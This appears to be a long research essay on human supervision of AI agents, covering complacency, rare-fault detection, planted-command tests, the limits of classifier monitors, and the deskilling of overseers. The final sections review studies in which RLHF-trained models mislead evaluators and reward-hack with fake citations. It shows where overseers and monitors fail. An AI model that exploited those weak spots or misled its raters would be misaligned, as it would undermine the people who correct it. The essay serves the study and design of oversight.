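Evidence is lacking partly because the necessary records are often missing or unavailable to outsiders. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person score the same output twice, and often lack the dates or variations in wording that such tests require. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that testing their prediction about growing exposure requires records of individual raters, which outsiders can't get. A company with those records and its old outputs could start with a few hundred anchors.

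## Trust and attention in people who supervise AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents have good records of how their users behave. When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the software can log the user's answer, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several analyses of how people use its agent, Claude Code. The change in users' attention is also simpler than criteria drift, because a user can stop looking for dangerous commands without changing their idea of what makes a command dangerous.

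### Trust, complacency and bias

John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude towards a system that might help people reach their goals, when they can't be sure it will and stand to lose if it doesn't. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. A user relies too much on an agent if they let it change databases unsupervised when it gets one change in five wrong, and too little if they retype its flawless formatting. Lee and See added that trust can be too coarse. Someone who reads one command in ten, whatever the command does, may check about the right number overall but too many that only affect formatting.

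Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people who monitor automatic systems in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that usually works. Automation bias is the habit of using a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, such as missing a deleted file because the agent never asked about it, and errors of commission, such as approving the deletion because the agent proposed it.

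Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention. They concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent it. People often start a coding agent so that they can do something else while it runs, which puts them in the conditions that produce complacency.

### How a run of successes reduces checking

Suppose a new user guesses that 1 command in 10 is harmful, and gives this guess as much weight as ten observations. After n harmless commands in a row, the user's estimate is 1/(10 + n). Reading a command carefully takes 20 seconds, and repairing the damage from a typical harmful command takes 10 minutes. Reading is worth the time as long as the estimate is above 20/600, or 1 in 30. The estimate falls to that level after 20 harmless commands, so the user stops reading.

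If the agent is reliable, it is reasonable for the user to save time by not reading its commands. But the user then learns much less from each one. An unread command that switches off a security log looks the same as a harmless one, so the user counts it as another success and trusts the agent more. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a similar loop, in which people become careless because nothing bad happens when they are.

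The reasoning also fails for rare disasters. If a command would wipe a company's main database and lose the company 100 hours of work, reading is worthwhile until the chance of such a command falls below 1 in 18,000. A user learns almost nothing about a risk that small from twenty harmless commands. But a user who thinks of "the agent's commands" as a single category will still stop reading every kind of command at the same time.

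Steady performance by an automated system seems to make people more complacent. In one experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey review, people caught far more failures of an automatic monitor when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

### Why people miss rare faults

Users who keep reading may still miss a dangerous command because such commands are rare. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a knife in an X-rayed bag. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

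Specialists also miss more targets when the targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press article, mammographers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where it was common.

How often people miss a kind of target seems to depend on how often that kind appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a user who often sees an agent try to delete files may stay alert to deletions and still miss its first attempt to upload a password.

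One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target. Suppose a user's impression of each command's danger is a number that averages 0 for safe commands and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The user stops any command with a number above some threshold. If half of all commands are dangerous, a threshold of 1 gives the fewest mistakes, and the user misses 16% of the dangerous ones. If only 5% are dangerous, the best threshold is about 2.5, and the user misses 68%.

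Dangerous commands are just as easy to tell from safe ones as before. The higher threshold reduces total mistakes from 16% of commands to about 4%, because the user stops hardly any safe ones. It is the better threshold if missing a dangerous command is no worse than stopping a safe one. If missing a dangerous command is 19 times as bad, the best threshold goes back to 1.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

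Other researchers emphasise attention or habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most misses to wandering thoughts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses come from getting used to pressing the same button. These accounts may be compatible with a higher threshold, because someone who presses "nothing there" while their mind wanders will look, in the statistics, like someone who demands more evidence.

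In Lyu and colleagues' dot task, feedback decided whether people called more or fewer dots blue as blue ones became rare. Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds rose more when people were told after every image whether they had been right. A user supervising an agent gets similar but lopsided feedback. Each time the user approves a command and nothing breaks, the approval seems right, but a leaked password may not come to light for months. Users should therefore tend to miss a larger share of dangerous commands as these become rarer. However, nearly all of this research used pictures, whereas the danger of a command lies in the meaning of its text.

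### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision varies with experience. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Among users with about 750 sessions, over 40% did. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

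Interruptions rise along with auto-approval, so the change doesn't look like simple complacency. Anthropic suggests that instead of approving each step, experienced users now let the agent work, watch what it does, and step in when something goes wrong. A good manager supervises a competent employee this way, and it may well be a better use of attention than reading 200 routine commands.

However, the interruption rate can rise without anyone becoming more watchful. In an invented example, users interrupt 21% of turns when the agent runs freely but 1% when they approve each step, because they can refuse a step instead of interrupting. If the share of turns that run freely rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. These match both of Anthropic's figures, even though users are as watchful in each mode as they were before.

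In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons listed is specifically about preventing harm. People who interrupt because the agent has misunderstood the task are paying attention to their work, but they might still overlook a command that completes the task and exposes a password.

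Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some support to the idea of better supervision. It examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Each instruction led to about 5 agent actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. About 15% of novice sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble.

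People who delegate more can also get better results. But the study measured knowledge of the subject, and a user can run 750 sessions without learning much about databases. The expertise ratings also partly reflected what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so good supervision helped users get rated as experts. And a session can succeed even if it includes a dangerous command that happened to do no harm.

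### Did users change, or did the cautious ones leave?

The February figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that any individual became more trusting. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the product and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 50 users auto-approve, so the rate doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behavior.

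The most experienced users in the data must also have been unusually heavy users. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much probably liked delegating to it from the start.

Anthropic could largely settle this by checking the first 50 sessions of users who later reached 750. If those users auto-approved 20% of their early sessions, they changed with experience, and if they auto-approved 40%, the rise comes from which users stayed. Both probably happened, because new users start with a default that asks about each action, and some will take time to find the auto-approve setting.

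Even a real change in individuals could be appropriate if the agent had improved, since people should correct a better agent less. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. To tell calibration from complacency, someone has to present users with a dangerous command from the agent and see whether they stop it.

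### The planted command

Anthropic later had a research vendor run such a test, which it reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

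The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky, decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

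In this test, requiring approval from both the human tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits the complacency account well. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when each tester would see the command, and people who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

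Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it promotes auto mode in the same announcement as a way to get more work done. The testers weren't using their own code and had little to lose, so real users might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and real users, who usually have no such reminder to pay attention, might do worse. The 13.6% figure probably doesn't carry over to a developer working on a bank's software, but the gap is 75 percentage points, so the figure could be well off and a gap would still remain.

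A classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on this test, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The post also says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. These tests are not enough to determine how far to trust one AI model's verdict on another.

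Few users seem to have been reviewing commands carefully anyway. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Together with the planted commands, the approval rate is reasonable evidence that many people click without reading. The rate alone wouldn't show this, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine.

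Anthropic cited the approval rate among its reasons for changing the product. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Past users' behaviour has therefore changed how the agent works for future users, including those who would have read every prompt. Second-order cybernetics describes this loop, although here the overseers' behaviour changed the agent's permissions and, as far as this evidence shows, not the model's training. The new default also makes the February curve hard to repeat, because users no longer have to choose to run the agent without approving each step.

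### Distrust, deference and explanations

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Similarly, an agent's user might check its work needlessly for months after one memorable accident.

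But people who say they distrust a machine may still defer to it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the pupil's five answers right or wrong, so the correct score was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the proposed score too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too generous. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed score came from either a colleague or an algorithm, and then asked for the teacher's own score.

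When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. Their scores were off by an average of 1.6 points with the algorithm label and 1.4 with the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the extra error at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too generous, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.3 points in either direction.

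On the whole, these teachers did not like the idea of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. Based on these attitudes, one would have expected them to check an algorithm's score more strictly than a colleague's. A company that wants to know how much its users rely on an agent should therefore measure what they do.

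Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred because they credited the harsh algorithm with ability and responsibility. But the researchers asked about these qualities only after the teachers had given their scores, so some teachers may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Deference also appeared strongest among teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

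Explaining an AI system's answers can make people rely on it more without helping them decide when to rely on it, which is the benefit developers often hope for. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews, with an AI system about as accurate as the people using it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

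Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that a persuasive but wrong justification from the agent can't affect the verdict. The classifier did worse at spotting overeager actions when Anthropic left in the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Human users normally read the agent's messages, and it would be worth testing whether they judge commands better without them.

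### Planted test faults

To reduce missed rare targets at airports, many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it immediately learn that it was a test, and screeners who do badly over a month get more training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their last experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. The students found 68.7% of the real targets when none were planted and 74.4% when some were. Planting targets helped even when nobody told the students which ones were tests, so the main benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. Feedback may have helped further, especially for the letter the researchers planted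 less often.

The benefit was narrow, however. In another of their experiments, when every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often. If a company planted only commands that delete files, its users might become good at noticing deletions but still miss a leaked password.

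The students also saw planted targets at a very high rate, one for every three real images (50 among 150). At that rate, a user who answers 90 real prompts a day would also see 30 fake dangerous ones, and would probably soon switch the prompts off.

A short daily exercise with many dangerous commands might help an agent's user notice such commands afterward, though the effect may not last all day. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with many weapons in the fourth set and few in the others. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

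*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases in breast screening did no better than having two people read each image. Planted cases could still be useful because a second reader is expensive, though one might be worth the cost for a few very risky actions.

Planted commands are useful for measuring attention even if they don't improve it. The vendor in Anthropic's study showed that someone can plant a dangerous prompt without running anything dangerous. If a company tested the same users this way several times a year, it could tell whether individuals were becoming less careful, which neither of Anthropic's studies could show.

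### Fewer prompts, and judging first

Another remedy is to ask people to approve fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that people think harder about plans. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more of the dangerous ones.

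The research on rare targets gives a better reason to expect an improvement. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 commands are dangerous. A user who reviews all of them will find a dangerous one once in a thousand prompts. Now suppose a classifier reviews them first and sends the user only the ones it blocks, which are 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the safe ones. (These percentages come from two different Anthropic tests, so this is only a rough estimate.) The user sees about 490 prompts, of which 89, or 18%, are dangerous. At that rate it is much easier to stay alert.

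Under this arrangement, the other 11 dangerous commands would run without anyone seeing them. Auto mode itself doesn't send every blocked command to the user. The agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Slowing people down is less promising. Becker and colleagues cite research in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, although Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a delay reduced it. A countdown on the "approve" button might help someone who clicks out of habit, but it could also give them time to get distracted.

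A more direct way to address the problem is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with several designs that made people think first, including one that asked for their own decision before showing the AI system's suggestion. People followed wrong suggestions less often with the designs that made them think first. But they gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others.

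The same approach might have helped the Greek teachers, who could have worked out a score from the checklist before seeing the 5. It is less practical for an agent that runs hundreds of commands, because a user who had to write each one first would have no use for the agent. But before opening an agent's plan, the user could list the files and systems the task should affect, then check the plan for anything not on the list. That takes a minute or two if the user still knows the system well enough to write the list.

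## Loss of the skill needed to judge

A user who has let an agent do all the work on a system may eventually be unable to say which files a plan should affect. Paying closer attention can help a distracted user catch a dangerous command, but a user who has forgotten how the database works may read every command carefully and still approve the wrong one.

### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how people who supervise automated industrial plants lose the skill to run them. Engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is often the hardest part. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while an unskilled one makes it swing back and forth past the target. Automation gives operators less practice, so this skill fades, and a former expert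 who has only been watching may be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. The alarm usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal to handle.

Bainbridge observed that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983, some people were already concerned that supervisors were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), in its discussion of de-skilling, raises the same worry about junior staff, because companies are most likely to give agents the simple tasks that junior staff would learn from.

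Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies even to operators who have kept their skills. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Practice can restore a skill that an overseer used to have, but it won't help much where the model is better than any person.

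A company may let its reviewers lose their skill even if it foresees the loss. Suppose a program checks 100 faulty software changes, and a practised reviewer catches half of the faults it misses. If the program misses 20, the reviewer catches 10. If a better program misses only 1, the reviewer catches half a fault on average, and paying for the reviewer's practice starts to look wasteful. But the same reviewer would catch 50 faults if the program were down.

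Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turn this reasoning into an economic model. In their numerical illustration, a company with a weaker checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. A company with the best checker detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it fails, because the company has stopped paying for routine practice. The company foresees this loss of skill and accepts it because doing so saves money overall. The figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real company, but the incentive seems realistic.

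### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They review studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, loss of skill and too much reliance on the system. They also describe research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

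Much of this evidence comes from people who use AI to help with their own work, so it is less informative about people whose main job is to judge AI. Mitchell and colleagues have a reason to combine the two groups, since the user of an agent is often its only overseer. Some of the evidence is also indirect. One small study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show whether they had become worse at judging essays.

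The rest of the argument is inference. Mitchell and colleagues expect careless approvals to affect later models, much as a rater's failure to check sources would. In their account, training comes to favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which give the next overseer even less to think about. They call this a "potential" feedback loop and cite no study that has traced the whole loop. The loop is plausible, but evidence that people lose skill does not show that their approvals have made a later model worse.

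They also answer the objection that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. They first reply that the objection relies on future advances that nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that some failures are unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. They also reply that RLHF can't make up for weakened judges, because it depends on those judges' approval. Developers would have to check the approvals against some independent measure of oversight quality.

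The second reply is stronger, but it applies only to methods that depend on people's approval. Training a model on whether its proofs pass a computer check depends much less on that approval. The first reply leaves open that alignment might eventually succeed. Even then, somebody would need the skill to judge that it had succeeded before it was safe to stop checking.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

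The best-known measurement of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

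Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with AI switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. AI usually raises detection, so either the doctors had become worse or the later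 patients had fewer adenomas. Some of the fall could also be chance, because rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning published in October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study, and lists seasonal variation among the other possible explanations.

If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did at least 648 examinations without AI in the later period, about four-fifths as many as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which is closer to a change in attention than to a loss of skill.

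A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
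|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, which is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once they stop using it. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on AI, since it didn't help them. The inexperienced ones were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the average of about 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline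 after AI arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called it "a reassuring signal".

### Experiments on programming, reasoning and writing

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, though most are short. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower on average, and hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the other group had run into more errors and had to fix them.

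Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more.

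Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the larger of the two fractions experiments, people worked through 11 problems with or without an AI assistant, then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. In a reading test, the figures were 76% and 89%. The drop in that fractions experiment was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers.

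Adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group had probably warmed up less, and may have lost patience with working alone. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Other studies find no lasting change, or a gain. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved writing such as emails and performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when people next wrote alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI learned more in the same time and still did better on unaided tests a week later. That paper also cites a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

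These results are probably mixed because people learn when AI helps them think, but not when it does the thinking for them. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that is better evidence for this than how people choose to use AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave school pupils GPT-4 for maths practice, and the pupils later did worse without it. A version built to act as a tutor reduced the harm.

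### People who evaluate AI models

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who evaluate AI models lose the skill to do it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap in the evidence on AI and skills. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations but don't show what people learned, while experiments that measure learning have rarely had more than about a thousand participants.

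How well the existing results apply depends on the overseer's job. They apply most closely to programmers who review an agent's code, because Shen and Tamkin deliberately tested skills that such reviewers need. An evaluator who used to read transcripts of a model's behaviour, and now reads an AI system's summary of them, is in much the same position as a doctor who uses AI detection. The results are harder to apply to a rater who compares answers by hand, because this person practises judging all day but may no longer write or research anything. It isn't clear how long someone can judge work well after they stop doing such work themselves.

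The evidence that AI can keep beginners from learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget. If that holds for AI evaluation, the greater danger is that the next generation of evaluators won't learn to judge well, and a company that tests only its senior staff won't notice. Testing people on their usual work won't reveal the problem either, because two people can produce the same work with AI while differing in skill. Yao (2026) makes this point in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers.

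### Practice without AI, and rotation

The obvious remedy is for people to keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI, and that they rotate between different tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

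Some industries already require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted skill at a manual approach better than total experience did. But pilots who fly by hand more often may have already been better at it, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of their evidence isolates the effect of practice.

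The evidence for rotation is weaker still. The Polish clinics had a form of it, with the AI on some days and off on others, and unaided detection fell. If the fall was real, alternating days didn't prevent it. The Norwegian results could suggest that longer periods without AI work better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

What people practise probably matters as much as how often. An evaluator could spend a morning each fortnight reading raw transcripts in which colleagues have already found the faults, then compare their findings. This would supply the feedback that Bainbridge thought operators needed. It wouldn't prepare anyone for faults that nobody has seen before, for which Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies.

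Waiting to train a team until its skill is needed is risky because training takes time. In an example from Gan and Gan, a team loses a tenth of its skill each month, and new training takes four months to have any effect. The team would have to start with about 37% more skill than it needs to have enough until the training starts to work.

A company could test whether practice works by randomly assigning half of its evaluators to a regular morning without AI, then giving everyone the same unaided test after six months. It would have to supervise both the practice and the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot, after stricter warnings.

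## Models trained on their judges' approval

An attentive, practised and consistent rater can still approve a wrong answer, and training on approval can make such mistakes more common. Suppose a model is asked questions it can't answer correctly. Raters approve 40% of its clumsy wrong answers and 65% of its convincing ones, and the model starts by writing equal numbers of each. If each round of training scales the share of each kind in proportion to its approval rate, convincing answers make up 62% after one round and 92% after five. The overall approval rate rises from about 53% to 63% over the five rounds, although all the answers are still wrong.

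If the model could also answer correctly, and raters approved 90% of correct answers, the same process would favour correct answers. Training on approval therefore improves a model where it can produce better answers and raters can recognise them.

Selection alone can make a model's errors more convincing, even if the model doesn't want approval or know that raters exist. Birds that eat the insects they can see leave behind those that look like twigs, and no insect has to plan its disguise. A model might also set out to mislead its raters, but a rise in convincing errors is weak evidence of that, because selection would produce the same rise. Similarly, the scoring rule that Carroll and colleagues analysed rewards a system for converting Bob whether or not the system aims to.

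An answer may fool a rater without changing the rater's standard. Or reading many answers may change what the rater believes or requires, which affects later judgements of other answers. Anchor items, such as last year's outputs, can help tell these cases apart, because a rater who was merely fooled should score them much as before.

### Judging answers before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on fooled judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had people judge the work of small language models before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had produced it.

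In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelance site Upwork, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

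The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Verdicts that were mistaken |
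|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed randomly between the two answers. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

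Wen and colleagues found that the same people made more mistakes when judging a model's answers after RLHF than before it. They say that RLHF "weakens humans' ability to evaluate", but the people's ability need not have declined, because the answers had become harder to judge.

### Problems with the reading task

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, casts doubt on the reading results. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length. By their estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions impossible for the model to answer from the remaining text. The reward models didn't see the passages at all, so they couldn't check answers against them.

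Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but supplied full passages, used a newer language model, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

The replication attributes the original result to the missing text. But in a run that cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must have made some difference too. The replication also didn't repeat the human part of the study. The trained model is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has tested whether those errors fool people more than the errors it made before training.

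Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that busy human judges can't check a long article either. The point about judges has some merit, but the one about software is weaker, because a developer who found that most questions were unanswerable would presumably fix them.

The programming result holds up better. The software shortened about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if flaws like this explained most of the effect. But the result depends on ten students, and the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment is reasonable evidence that RLHF can produce more convincing errors when correct answers are hard to find and check, but poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

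### Findings since 2024

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports experiments in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language on one set of tests, including unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. These figures don't show how many people believed the answers.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a mild form of reward hacking in released models that nobody had set out to corrupt. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to reward. The finding is more relevant to ordinary products than experiments on deliberately flawed training are, but the cause of a behaviour is harder to establish in a finished model than in one trained for an experiment.

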